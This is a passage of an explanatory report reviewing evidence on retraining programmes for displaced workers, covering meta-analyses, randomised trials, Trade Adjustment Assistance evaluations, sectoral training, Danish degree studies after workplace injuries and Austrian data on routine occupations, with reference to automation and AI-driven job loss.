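The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015), which covers 857 estimates from 207 evaluations of active labour market policies. It includes only studies with a comparison group or a statistical correction for selection. The table shows the average effect on the share of participants in work, in percentage points, by time since the programme ended.

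| Programme | Under 1 year | 1 to 2 years | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +2.0 | +6.6 | +6.7 |
| Job-search assistance | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Subsidised jobs in private firms | +1.1 | +6.2 | +21.1 |
| Subsidised jobs in the public sector | +3.6 | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| All programmes, including mixed ones | +1.6 | +5.4 | +8.7 |

An effect of 6 or 7 percentage points is substantial. For comparison, American men over 25 with a two-year college degree have an employment rate about 10 points higher than those who finished only high school. However, the table measures time from the end of the programme, so its figures leave out the work that trainees missed during the course.

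Averages like these can mislead, because the studies that report long-term effects are not always the ones that report short-term effects. The 21-point figure for subsidised private jobs rests on only 16 estimates. When Card and colleagues followed the same programmes over time, the effect of subsidised jobs no longer grew, but the effect of training still did, mostly between the first and second year after the course. Across all types of programme, the average effect hardly changed after the second year. Training therefore seems to need about two years to show its value, but there is no reason in these data to expect a further rise.

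Results also differ widely between programmes. Two years or more after the course, 67% of the estimates for training were positive and statistically significant, while the other third showed no clear benefit. Gains were larger for women and the long-term unemployed, and smaller for older workers, who make up a large share of displaced workers. People who entered a programme while drawing unemployment insurance, the group most like the newly displaced, gained nothing in the first year but 4.3 points in the second and 8.5 points later.

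Programmes also did better in recessions, especially if participants enrolled in a downturn and finished in a recovery, possibly because the lock-in effect does less harm when there are few jobs to miss. But Card and colleagues point out that the programmes and the people who enrol in them may also change in a recession.

Randomised experiments gave similar results on average to other methods, so selection bias does not seem to explain the overall pattern. However, only about 13% of the training estimates came from experiments. None of the estimates from Germany, Austria or Switzerland did, and those three countries supplied a third of the whole collection. The average gain of 6.7 points in employment is good evidence that training often helps people find work, but few of the studies recorded what the programmes cost, so it is not enough to judge whether the courses were worth the money.

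### The American experiment

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who is offered a programme, so the groups should differ only by chance. The largest experiment on American job centres covered WIA, the predecessor of WIOA. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, by the research company Mathematica, reports the results after 30 months. Mathematica picked 28 local areas at random and assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to three groups between November 2011 and April 2013. One group could use everything WIA offered, including WIA-funded training. A second could get individual help from staff but no WIA-funded training for 15 months. The third could use only the basic services open to anyone.

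Mathematica found that individual help from staff raised earnings over the follow-up period. To isolate the effect of training, it compared people who had access to all services with people who had access only to staff help. This comparison was much less informative, because the lottery decided only who could apply for WIA funding for a course. People with full access did not have to train, and some could not because they failed to qualify or their local area had run out of money. Those offered only staff help could still train at their own expense or with a Pell Grant, and could apply for WIA funding after the 15 months.

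Suppose, using invented numbers, that training raises earnings by $3,000 a year, and that 40% of the first group and 30% of the second take a course. The lottery then changes the behaviour of only one person in ten, so average earnings in the two groups differ by $300, which normal variation in pay can easily hide. An estimate near zero would show that access to WIA money made little difference to the average applicant, but not that the courses were useless. The follow-up was also short, so someone who began a two-year course a few months after the lottery would have had hardly any time to use the qualification.

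Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) add in their Mathematica report that the results might have been different in a stronger economy or with more generous funding. They expect the findings to hold under WIOA, which offers similar services to similar people.

Earlier American experiments with displaced workers also tested training and job-search help together. In a Texas programme of 1984 and 1985, the offer of help raised men's earnings by about 8% and women's by nearly 34%, although only the women's gain was statistically significant. But 62% of the men and half of the women who took part received only job-search assistance. In Buffalo, New York, where the measured gains were even larger, only 18% of participants had classroom training as their main activity. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 1990 review by Duane Leigh, which concluded that job-search help was about as effective as retraining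 and much cheaper. Later results were mixed, with a job-search programme raising earnings by about 10% in Washington, DC, and a similar one having no effect in Florida.

### Community college courses for displaced workers

Studies of people who took courses are more informative about training itself, but researchers must account for selection in who chooses to enrol. Jacobson and colleagues used records of 65,000 Washington State workers who lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994, many of them in aircraft manufacturing and wood products. About 15% completed at least one community college course around the time they lost their jobs. Most of these students took only a few classes, and on average they earned credits worth about 0.6 of an academic year.

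A full year of credits raised later earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Workers aged 35 and over gained nearly as much, at 7% for men and 10% for women. The type of course mattered more than the worker's age. A year of courses with more quantitative content, whether vocational or academic, raised men's earnings by about 14% and women's by 29%. There was little sign that other courses raised earnings, and some may have lowered them. Yet these other courses made up about half of the credits men completed and nearly two thirds of those women completed.

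The researchers then estimated whether a year of college was worth its cost. Students paid about $1,500 of the $8,000 in teaching costs, and taxpayers paid the rest. Each dollar returned between $2.27 and $4.52 to workers, depending on age and sex. The return to society was $2.04 per dollar for younger men and women, $1.49 for older women and $1.34 for older men. For these figures, the researchers counted only half of the estimated earnings loss during study as a cost, because students may have had trouble finding work anyway. For older men, the annual rate of return to society is 10.8% if they lost no earnings and 3.9% if they lost the full estimated amount.

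A more serious weakness is the assumption that gains last for the rest of a person's working life, which Jacobson and colleagues put at 36 years for younger workers and 22 for older ones. If the gains stopped after ten years and nothing else changed, each dollar spent on retraining would return about 75 to 88 cents to society, a loss in all four groups. The gains from some courses may not last even ten years. Orley Ashenfelter studied people who trained in 1964 under the Manpower Development and Training Act, which Congress had passed two years earlier to help workers displaced by new technology. In the second year after training, their earnings gains ranged from 4% for white men to 29% for women from minorities. Women kept their gains for at least five years, but men's shrank considerably.

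The students in Washington State were better educated than other displaced workers, but they had earned less in their old jobs than people with that much education usually do, and they tended to come from industries with slower employment growth. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but no record shows who expected to benefit most from going back to college. Jacobson and colleagues warn that a bigger subsidy would attract people who expect less from a course, so the average gain would probably fall.

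### Two evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance

TAA, with its long courses, should have been a better test of substantial retraining. The two main evaluations reached opposite conclusions.

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Labor Department, compared participants in 26 states with other unemployed manufacturing workers from the same areas. Most people in the study had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. The researchers matched them on details in their benefit claims and later on answers to a telephone survey. They could not assign the benefits by lottery because everyone the department certified had a legal right to them.

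Participants studied more. About 66% took some education or training, against 27% of the comparison group, and they spent an average of 49 weeks on it, against 6 weeks. About 51% earned a qualification, against 21%. But they earned far less in the first two years, consistent with the lock-in effect, and never fully caught up. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants worked 33 weeks, against 35 for the comparison group, and earned about $3,300 less. For younger participants, the difference was no longer statistically significant by the end, but older participants remained behind throughout.

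Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, constructed a comparison group differently. The Labor Department gave each TAA petition to one of its investigators in Washington, who decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. Supervisors assigned cases mainly according to who had time, and partly according to who knew the industry. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others, so two similar groups of workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their petitions.

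For each petition, Hyman first measured the investigator's leniency as the share of their other petitions that they approved. Leaving out the petition itself keeps its merits from affecting the score. Hyman then compared workers from the same narrow industry and adjusted for the investigator's experience in that industry, because the department did not assign specialists at random. Workers with lenient and strict investigators had similar earnings before their layoffs, as one would expect if the assignment was close to random.

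The last step is to calculate the effect of approval from the difference in leniency. Petitions that went to an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher were about 6 points more likely to succeed. Suppose workers with the more lenient investigator later earned an average of $300 a year more, an invented figure. Only 6 in every 100 of them were approved because of the investigator, so the whole difference must come from those 6, and the effect of approval is $300 divided by 0.06, or $5,000 a year. This works only if leniency affects earnings solely through TAA. Employers who knew that their staff qualified for TAA might have dismissed more people, for example, so Hyman left out anyone who lost their job after the decision.

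The estimated effect of retraining depends heavily on the method used. A simple comparison of approved and rejected workers suggests that approval lowered later earnings by $964 a year. With the investigator method, approved workers lost about $10,000 in income while training but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. Roughly two thirds of the gain came from working more often and one third from higher wages. The yearly advantage shrank steadily and was gone by the tenth year. A 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* reports the same gain and decline.

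| | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | TAA participants in 26 states, most of whom lost their jobs in 2005–06 | About 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and Washington, DC, with earnings data for 1990–2011 |
| Compared with | Matched unemployed workers from manufacturing | Workers whose petitions went to stricter investigators |
| Effect estimated | Taking part in TAA | Approval for TAA in borderline cases |
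| Follow-up | Four years | Ten years |
| Result | $3,300 less in the fourth year | About $50,000 more in total, with no yearly gain left by year ten |

The $50,000 estimate applies to workers whose petitions a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. Workers whose factory had obviously moved to Mexico don't affect the estimate, because every investigator would have approved their petition. Hyman acknowledges that some of the borderline layoffs may have had other causes, including automation. That makes the result somewhat more relevant to technological change, but the records don't show which workers lost their jobs to machines.

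The method also cannot separate the effect of training from that of the extra income. Approval gave workers both paid courses and longer unemployment benefits, and the benefits were worth more, typically $15,000 a year against $7,500 for training. The extra income could have helped by itself, for instance by letting people wait for a better job. Hyman still credits the training, mainly because gains did not fade in states where TAA courses were longer. That is suggestive, but workers generally had to be in training to keep receiving the benefits, so states with longer courses also tended to pay people for longer. Those states may have differed in other ways too.

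### Why the two TAA studies disagree

The length of the follow-up does not explain the disagreement. Hyman estimates that the gains appear soon after training and are largest in the early years, so a four-year study should have covered some of the years with the largest gains.

Bad timing is a better explanation. The participants whom Schochet and colleagues studied enrolled when jobs were fairly plentiful, and many finished their courses during the worst recession in decades. Most of the comparison group had gone back to work before the recession began. Card and colleagues found that the opposite sequence, enrolling in a recession and finishing when jobs are plentiful, was the most favourable. The workers in Hyman's study lost their jobs over a much longer period, so a single recession affected the average less.

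Selection probably matters as well. Workers received TAA's weekly payments only after using up their ordinary unemployment benefits, so many participants had already gone months without finding a job, while the main comparison group included people who had found one quickly. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had also used up their benefits, TAA had a positive effect on employment and no effect on earnings in the final quarter. They treat this as the most favourable estimate. Changing the comparison group therefore reduces the loss to roughly zero, but the estimate remains far below Hyman's gain.

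Hyman's design deals with selection better, because workers could not choose their investigator. The size of the effect is harder to accept. Approved workers earned an average of $10,256 a year more in the second to tenth years after the decision, or 38% of what they had earned before the layoff. Nine years of such gains add up to more than the cumulative estimate of $50,000, partly because that estimate subtracts income lost during training and treats years outside the data as years without pay. Only about half of eligible workers used TAA's main benefits, so the effect on those who did would have to be about twice as large. By comparison, an extra year of ordinary schooling raises earnings by about 10%. It is reasonable to conclude that TAA helped many borderline applicants for several years, but not to expect a similar programme to raise pay by 38%.

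Even with gains on that scale, the extra tax that participants paid did not cover what TAA cost. Hyman estimates that the annual return to society was between 0% and 9.1% after including the economic cost of raising taxes. Hyman considers this range cautious, partly because many approved workers never used the programme.

### Which courses worked and why gains faded

As in Washington State, the choice of course seems to have mattered. *Understanding the Employment Outcomes of Trainees in the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (Berk, 2012) examined the trainees from the national evaluation four years after they lost their jobs. Women who had trained for office work, or as health practitioners or technicians, such as nurses, did better than women who had trained in other fields. Only the health practitioners and technicians earned as much, on average, as they had before. People who found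 work in the field they had studied did better than those who found work in other fields, and those who started their courses early did better than those who waited.

Longer courses were not clearly associated with better results. People who earned a certificate or degree worked more weeks but did not have higher earnings. Berk cautions that none of these patterns proves cause and effect. Someone who can complete a nursing course might have found a good job without it, and people who start training late have less time to show results by the fourth year.

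Hyman suggests that the gains from TAA faded because the skills went out of date. Between 2001 and 2007, trainees' most common target occupations included medical assistant and nursing aide, as well as computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. Employers were hiring for these jobs at the time. Some workers displaced from the men's clothing industry retrained as sewing-machine operators in the same industry. Software has since taken over much of the typing and record-keeping in the office jobs, and AI could likewise make a newly learned office skill obsolete within a few years. But Hyman did not test occupation by occupation whether outdated skills explain the faded gains, and the comparison group may simply have caught up.

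In other respects the TAA results are harder to apply to AI. Import competition mostly closed factories, often in places with few other employers. Office workers who lose jobs to AI may live in cities with many more openings. That would make it easier to find work that uses their retraining, but they would also give up more earnings by spending two years out of work.

### Whether trainees take jobs from other people

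All these evaluations compare trainees with other workers and assume that the training does not affect those other workers. That assumption fails if an employer with one vacancy hires a trainee instead of someone from the comparison group. The evaluation then counts the trainee's job as a benefit of the course, although the number of people in work is the same. Suppose a programme trains 100 people in a town and 10 more of them find jobs than would have without it. If 6 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other unemployed people in the town, the programme has raised employment by only 4. If some of those 6 people are in the comparison group, the evaluation also overstates the benefit to the trainees, because it counts the others' losses as part of the trainees' gain.

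Direct evidence on how often training helps participants at the expense of other job seekers is scarce, according to Card and colleagues. Comparing individuals within a town cannot settle the question. Researchers would have to vary the share of job seekers trained in each town, preferably at random, and check whether untrained job seekers do worse where that share is higher.

Hyman offers two indirect arguments that TAA did more than help its participants get jobs that other people would otherwise have taken. Participants earned higher wages as well as working more. In areas of high unemployment, approved workers were also more likely to change industry and to move to another area, which would be surprising if they were just taking the local jobs that their former colleagues wanted. But workers who move still compete with job seekers in their new area. Two thirds of the gain came from more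 time in work, and other people might otherwise have had that work. In the worst case, only the remaining third, about $16,500 of the $50,000, would be a gain to the country as a whole.

The risk that a retrained worker takes a job from someone else depends on the number of vacancies in the new occupation. A displaced clerk who qualifies as a nurse and fills a post that a hospital had been unable to fill takes nobody's job. If the same clerk learns bookkeeping in a town where firms are cutting their accounts departments, any job the clerk finds through the course will probably come at the expense of another bookkeeper.

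## Programmes with large gains: employer-linked training and full degrees

Organisers of sectoral training ask employers in one local industry, such as health care or information technology (IT), which jobs are hard to fill and what a beginner needs to know, and then prepare people for those jobs. Community organisations in the United States developed the approach from the late 1980s, mostly for people on low incomes without a college degree, and Congress made it part of WIOA in 2014. The best of these programmes have raised earnings by 30% or more. Researchers in Denmark have measured larger gains from university degrees for people whose injuries keep them from returning to manual work. Neither type of programme was designed for workers such as a 50-year-old who has lost a well-paid office job to software.

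### The parts of a sectoral programme

WorkAdvance is a typical example. Four organisations in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma enrolled people in it between 2011 and 2013. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes how staff first screened applicants, who had to meet conditions such as passing a drug test. Depending on the site, applicants needed a high school qualification or reading and maths skills at a 6th to 10th grade level. They also had to attend interviews and preliminary sessions, which probably discouraged the less motivated.

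Those admitted attended 5 to 12 sessions, mostly full days, on general workplace skills. They then trained for an occupation, for 15 weeks at the IT provider Per Scholas and for 2 to 32 weeks elsewhere. The aim was a certificate that many employers in the industry recognise. Staff found openings for the trainees and kept in touch with them and their new employers, so that trainees were less likely to lose their jobs over problems at work or at home.

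Employers have a reason not to provide such training themselves. A hospital that pays for a widely recognised certificate may lose the newly qualified worker to another hospital. Economists therefore expect firms to provide too little training in skills that their competitors can also use. Low-paid workers can seldom afford the course on their own. Katz and colleagues think sectoral programmes partly fill this gap.

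### Four randomised trials

Katz and colleagues review four trials with a total of 6,465 participants. In each trial, researchers offered places at random to eligible applicants who had passed the screening, then compared everyone offered a place with everyone refused one.

| Trial | Participants | Who took part | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | 1,014 | Low-income adults at three established programmes | 29% | None after year 2 |
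| WorkAdvance | 2,564 | Low-income adults at four providers | 14% | 12% in year 6 |
| Project Quest | About 340 | Mostly Hispanic women in San Antonio, training for health care | Slight loss, as most were still studying | 15% in year 11 |
| Year Up | 2,544 | People aged 18 to 24 | 39% | 30% in year 7 |

Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* reports the last figure for Year Up, equal to $8,251 a year, and finds no sign that the gain was shrinking. Such persistence is unusual. The yearly gain Hyman found for Trade Adjustment Assistance, for example, had disappeared by the tenth year.

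Trainees earned more mainly because they got better jobs. In the second and third years of WorkAdvance, average earnings rose by 13%, but the number of quarters in which people had any earnings rose by only 5%. The share working in the industry they had trained for went from 21% to 45%. That shift probably explains only part of the increase in earnings. To explain all of it, a job in the target industry would have to pay about $10,500 a year more than a job elsewhere, but in the control group, people with jobs in the target industry earned only about $5,000 more than the rest. WorkAdvance probably also helped people get better jobs within the industry, or outside it.

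### Why results differ between sites

The average for WorkAdvance hides large differences between its providers.

| Provider | Target jobs | Increase in share working in target industry | Change in annual earnings, years 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | IT | 42 points | +$4,877 (31%) |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care and manufacturing | 18 points | +$1,532 (12%) |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transport and manufacturing | 23 points | +$870 (6%) |
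| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | Pest control and environmental clean-up | 11 points | −$90 (−1%) |

Only the gain at Per Scholas is statistically significant. Differences in pay between the target jobs explain much of the ranking. Many Per Scholas trainees became network administrators, who earned an average of about $63,000 nationally, while the most common target job in Ohio was personal care aide, at about $13,000. St. Nick's moved participants into its chosen industry, but jobs there paid little more than the ones participants would have had anyway.

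Per Scholas also had years of experience, while Madison Strategies and Towards Employment had to build most of their programmes from scratch. At first, the two tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them. They considered the results poor and began training participants first. Later participants at both providers did better than earlier ones. This suggests that job-search help is not enough without training, but the difference could be due to chance.

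Higher spending did not always bring better results. Per Scholas cost $4,459 more per person than the services its control group used, and raised earnings by $28,661 over five years. St. Nick's cost $7,527 more per person than its control group's services, and its benefits did not cover its costs.

### Screening and experienced workers

Both trial groups had passed the screening, so it cannot explain the gap between them. But the results apply only to people who pass it. Suppose a course raises annual earnings by $5,000 for applicants who pass the screening and does nothing for those who fail, and that half of all applicants fail. If the provider admitted everyone, the average gain would fall to $2,500 at the same cost per person. The real drop could be larger, since employers may interview a provider's trainees partly because they trust its screening.

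Workers displaced in mid-career would mostly pass the screening, but they have more income to recover. People in the WorkAdvance control group earned an average of $14,636 a year, counting those without work. Someone who used to earn $60,000 and loses 25%, as estimated for Pennsylvania, earns $45,000, or $15,000 a year less. The $4,877 gained at Per Scholas would make up about a third of that loss. A 31% gain on the remaining $45,000 would make up nearly all of it, but only if a course of a few months led to a job paying almost $60,000. Computer support specialist, the most common job among Per Scholas trainees, paid about $49,000 on average.

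What produced these gains may also help experienced workers less. Many trainees had been shut out of well-paid industries by discrimination or because they lacked contacts or a degree, and the provider vouched for them. A claims manager with 20 years in insurance has usually had access to such employers, but fewer of them now need that manager's knowledge. Katz and colleagues see a place for short sectoral courses among dislocated workers, which is reasonable for those who were on low pay or whose skills are close to what a growing industry needs. But the trials recruited low-income applicants, and Year Up admits nobody over 24, so they provide little evidence about people who have lost good jobs.

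### What happened when programmes grew

Later trials had mixed results. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28% in the second year. A college programme in Arizona helped many more people gain health care qualifications, but it had not detectably raised earnings by the third year. Three other health care programmes, with courses of six to eight months, also produced no detectable earnings gain within three years. Katz and colleagues note that people offered places in these three programmes received little more training than the control groups, and that the programmes trained people for lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did.

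Year Up shows how hard these programmes can be to expand. Its original programme consists of six months of classes and a six-month internship, and cost $28,290 per participant, according to AmeriCorps, the US agency for national service. Employers paid 59% of that in return for interns, so the programme can grow only as fast as it finds firms willing to pay nearly $17,000 per intern. Year Up therefore developed a cheaper version that relies on colleges for much of the teaching. Its enrolment rose from 500 in 2015 to 1,926 in 2018, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education.

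A trial of Year Up's college version with 552 young people found no statistically significant effect on earnings in the second and third years, the foundation Arnold Ventures reports in *Two Randomized Controlled Trials of Year Up's Professional Training Corps (PTC)*. A trial this small could miss a moderate gain, but probably not one as large as the original programme's. Fein and Maynard (2022), in *Improvement Testing in the Year Up Professional Training Corps Program*, still think colleges may be able to match the original results, but expect it to be hard.

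Growth also makes trainees more likely to take jobs that other people would have had. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment by Bruno Crépon and others that tested this by randomly varying both who received job-search help and how many job seekers in an area received it. The young people who got help found work largely at the expense of others where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Although the experiment did not test training, a sectoral provider that keeps expanding will eventually run out of posts that employers struggle to fill.

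### A degree after a workplace accident

A 15-week course rarely leads to a profession. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) studies people who took a bachelor's degree after an accident at work permanently reduced what they could earn. Accidents are useful to researchers because they happen suddenly and largely at random among people in the same occupation. They injure about 0.6% of workers in Denmark each year, slightly more than the share who lose their jobs in mass layoffs.

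To avoid selection bias, the researchers used the fact that Danish vocational certificates differ in the access they give to higher education. A carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, while a landscape gardener with a similar amount of schooling must first complete three years of high school. People choose their trade at about 16, on average 27 years before the accident, so hardly anyone can have chosen it with an injury in mind.

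The 2023 working paper by Humlum and colleagues compares craft workers with and without direct access to a degree, giving more weight to those without access who resembled the others in age, schooling, pay, occupation and injury. The two groups had similar school grades and parental backgrounds, and spent about equally long in hospital after their accidents. They also did equally well after minor injuries, which lead almost nobody to study. The same was true of the two groups among workers over 55, who do not enrol even if their certificate allows it. If carpenters coped better with setbacks than gardeners, a gap should have appeared in these cases too.

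Direct access raised the share of injured workers who enrolled by about 10 percentage points and the whole group's average earnings by about 10% of their pre-accident level. By the same reasoning as in Hyman's study, the entire gain went to the one worker in ten who enrolled because of access, so each of these workers gained roughly a full former salary. The gain is this large only because they would otherwise have earned almost nothing. Humlum and colleagues estimate that without the degree they would all have ended up on disability benefits, whereas about 80% of those who retrained found work.

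Ten years after the accident, the retrained workers who had jobs earned 25% more than before it. But uninjured workers' pay also rose over those years, and the retrained workers earned only about 3% more than they would have without the accident. Their lifetime income, including the years they spent studying for a degree, was about 1% lower than it would have been without the accident.

The government got back four times what it spent on tuition and income support. A disabled worker in Denmark can draw about $2,700 a month in benefits until retirement, whereas one who retrains and finds work as a construction architect pays tax. By the same calculation, the government would have lost money if it had retrained these people before their accidents, when they had jobs. The public return therefore depends on what a worker would do without the course. The government makes no comparable saving when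 it retrains a displaced worker who would have found a similar job within six months.

### Who enrolled

Most injured workers never went back to education. Even among those with direct access to a degree, only about 13% had enrolled in any formal course ten years after the accident. More than 80% of those who started a degree finished it. The American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025) reports that roughly 30% of workers in their 20s and 30s enrolled, compared with 7% of those in their 40s and almost nobody over 50.

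Humlum and colleagues estimate that about a third of workers in their 40s would gain from a degree, and that the next person to enrol would be about $75,000 better off over a lifetime. The margin of error is wide, especially for the gain to the workers themselves. Student counsellors and caseworkers told the researchers that many older people do not know which courses are open to them. If that is the main obstacle, better advice would be a cheap remedy. But some 45-year-olds may know about the courses and not want four years of lectures and exams, and advice would not change their minds. The people who enrolled because they had access were also younger, had better school grades and more educated parents, and lived closer to a college.

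### Mental health and partners

Humlum and Plato (2025), in *Reskilling and Resilience*, followed 4,008 injured men from the same craft trades, along with their partners. Although the injuries were purely physical, they led 10 to 15% of the men to start taking antidepressants. Access to a degree reduced this share, and Humlum and Plato calculate that retraining prevented one case of depression for every two or three men who enrolled. The benefit was greatest while the men were studying, before they had earned anything from the degree, so the prospect of a new career may have helped more than the money.

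Partners benefited as much, but later. About 7% of the women whose partners had no access to a degree began taking antidepressants, compared with 2% of those whose partners had access. Women in the first group also worked less, and were more likely to stay in the relationship than if there had been no accident. In the second group, women's employment was less affected and separations rose by about 3 percentage points. Humlum and Plato suggest that retraining freed some women from caring for a partner who could not work. Retraining may also have changed what the men wanted from life.

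These estimates are less certain than the effects on earnings. Only about 11 in 100 men enrolled because they had access, so the researchers divide each difference between the groups by 0.11, which makes any error about nine times as large. Their cost-benefit calculation compares $69,695 in education costs with $270,062 in extra earnings for the worker, then adds about $90,000 in earnings for the partner and $134,000 for the better mental health of both. The mental health figure assumes that a year in full health is worth $100,000 and that depression reduces that value by a fifth. The degree is a good investment even without these assumptions, but the claim that the wider benefits add 83% to the worker's gain depends on them.

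### From injury to automation

Unlike an injured carpenter, who can no longer do work that employers still want, a worker displaced by a machine still has the ability but fewer employers need it. Displaced workers can usually find some other job. In an online supplement to *Changing Tracks*, Humlum and colleagues compare accidents with mass layoffs in Denmark. Laid-off workers at first earned 16% less than similar workers but only 4% less ten years later, while injured workers recovered hardly any of their loss.

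Few people enrol in a degree after a mass layoff, possibly because they usually get only a student grant. People who study after an injury can receive an income equal to the disability benefit, which is three times as much. The researchers think degrees would pay off mainly for people who had manual jobs and then spent at least a year on benefits. By their estimate, such workers account for 15.8% of what mass layoffs cost the public budget. With other cut-offs for manual work and time on benefits, the share ranges from 4% to about 22%.

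The findings apply best to manual workers who lose their jobs to robots and would otherwise never work again, because workers in jobs exposed to robots were far more likely than others to come from the manual occupations in the study. The findings apply less well to office workers displaced by AI. The Danish degrees led people out of physical work and into jobs that depend on analysis and writing, where AI exposure tends to be high.

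Nursing assistants can go straight into a nursing degree, but in the working paper, access to the degree did not improve injured assistants' chances of employment. Nursing, like assistants' work, is physically hard. An office worker displaced by AI would probably gain just as little from a degree that led to another job with the same tasks.

### The risk that the target job changes

Every retraining course is a bet that the new occupation will still need people when the course ends and for some years after. A degree is the bigger bet, because it costs more and takes longer to pay off. A simple formula shows how much the risk matters:

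E = g Σ_{t=L+1}^{T} (1 − h)^t − K

E is the expected net gain, L the length of the course in years, and T the number of years from enrolment to retirement. K is the total cost, including lost earnings, and g is the extra amount the worker earns each year after the course. Each year, there is a chance h that technology permanently eliminates this extra amount, so (1 − h)^t is the chance that it still exists in year t.

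The table applies the formula, without discounting, to two invented courses for a 45-year-old who will retire at 65. The short course takes a year, costs $10,000 and raises earnings by $4,000 a year. The degree takes four years, costs $100,000 and raises earnings by $20,000 a year.

| Yearly risk | Chance that the gain is lost before a four-year degree ends | Expected net gain, short course | Expected net gain, degree |
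|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $66,000 | $220,000 |
| 5% | 19% | $35,000 | $73,000 |
| 10% | 34% | $18,000 | −$4,000 |
| 20% | 59% | $3,000 | −$68,000 |

If both courses carry the same risk, the degree is a much better choice than the short course in a stable occupation, but a worse one if the risk reaches 10% a year. The risks can differ, however. If the degree teaches skills that are useful in several occupations and the short course teaches one piece of software, the annual risk might be 5% for the degree and 20% for the short course, which would make the degree much better.

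Past results cannot determine the right value of h, because the people in all four trials enrolled before current AI systems existed and the Danish records end in 2017. The gains from Project Quest did last at least eleven years, which Katz and colleagues take as a sign that sectoral programmes do more than exploit a temporary shortage.

Providers of short courses can at least change what they teach. Per Scholas taught computer repair in the early 2000s, which raised second-year earnings by 35%, and a wider range of IT skills a decade later, which raised them by 26%. But such changes mostly help later students, and someone who learned computer repair in 2004 might have needed another course by 2012.

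Workers can reduce the risk by building on what they already know. Injured craft workers in Denmark, for example, chose degrees close to their old trades, and Humlum told the American Economic Association that none had switched to programming. A carpenter who becomes a construction architect still understands how a building fits together, which should remain useful even if software produces the drawings.

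A cheaper option is to certify skills that workers already learned on the job. In *The Work-to-School Transition*, Bennett (2022) studied high school dropouts in Norway who lost their jobs early in their careers. After the government expanded a scheme for certifying vocational skills, more of them obtained a certificate and they lost significantly less income. Such a certificate takes little time away from work, but it is worth having only while employers still need the skill.

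## Retraining workers from automated and AI-exposed jobs

Most evaluations of retraining do not record why participants lost their jobs, so they cannot show whether courses work less well for people whose skills a machine has replaced. A few researchers have come closer to an answer by grouping job seekers by their previous occupation. An unemployed clerk then counts as threatened by technology because computers can do much of a clerk's work, even if the clerk's employer closed for some other reason. The results therefore describe people from vulnerable occupations, only some of whom lost their jobs to technology.

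### Austrian job seekers from routine occupations

Austria spent 0.44% of GDP on training for the unemployed and similar groups in 2016, compared with 0.03% in the United States. *Automation, Offshoring, and the Role of Public Policies* (Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer, 2019) uses a random sample of 30,000 men and 30,000 women from about a million Austrians who were unemployed at some point between 2000 and 2013. Social security records show when these people found work and what it paid, and employment service files show their last occupation and the dates of any training course.

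The study measures the risk of automation with an index of routine task intensity:

RTI = ln[R / (M × A)]

R is the amount of routine work in an occupation, meaning tasks that follow set rules. M is manual work that needs coordination of eye, hand and foot, such as driving, and A is abstract work, such as planning and mathematics. The scores come from American job descriptions and do not change over the period. A cashier scores about one standard deviation higher on the index than a welder. Robots can weld, so the index is probably a better guide to replacement by computers than by robots.

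To separate the effect of a course from the kind of person who takes it, Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer model how quickly people find work. In simplified notation,

θ(t) = λ(t) exp(βx + γR + δD(t) + ν)

θ(t) is the rate at which someone still unemployed on day t finds a job, and λ(t) is how that rate usually changes as unemployment gets longer. The known characteristics x include age and previous pay, and R is now the routine index. D(t) is 0 until a course begins and 1 afterwards, so δ is the effect of training. ν covers lasting characteristics missing from the records, such as ability.

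An able job seeker has a high ν, which speeds up the search before and after the course, whereas δ affects it only from the day the course starts. The records cover about six periods of unemployment per man and five per woman, so the researchers can compare different searches by the same person. The method fails if people know their starting date in advance and stop applying for jobs while they wait. That is unlikely to be common in Austria, where caseworkers assign courses at short notice and can cut the benefits of anyone who refuses a suitable job.

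In 2000, unemployed men whose previous occupation was one standard deviation more routine found work at an 8% lower rate. The gap grew to 16% by 2014, while for women it stayed at about 15%. People from more routine occupations who did find work earned more and were less likely to lose the new job than people from less routine occupations, which suggests that employers were keeping fewer routine jobs but making them better.

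Training raised men's job-finding rate by about 75%, and women's by slightly more. If a typical man had a 10% chance of finding a job in a given month in 2014, these estimates imply that a man from a more routine occupation had a chance of about 8.4%. Training would have raised the routine worker's chance to nearly 15% and the typical man's to 17.5%. Training can therefore more than make up for a routine background, but an untargeted programme leaves the gap between the two men in place.

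At least at first, caseworkers targeted training at people from more routine occupations, sending them on courses at a rate about 21% higher in 2000. Partly for this reason, training shortened the search for work by 19.5% for men and 21% for women from these occupations, compared with about 15% for people from average occupations.

These percentages exclude the time spent in training, which averages about three months. Someone who would otherwise have searched for six months searches for about one month less but trains for three, and so starts work later. Trainees also earned less in their new jobs than similar people who had not trained, and women who trained left those jobs at an 11% higher rate. There is good evidence that courses shorten the search afterwards, but it does not establish that trainees were better off overall.

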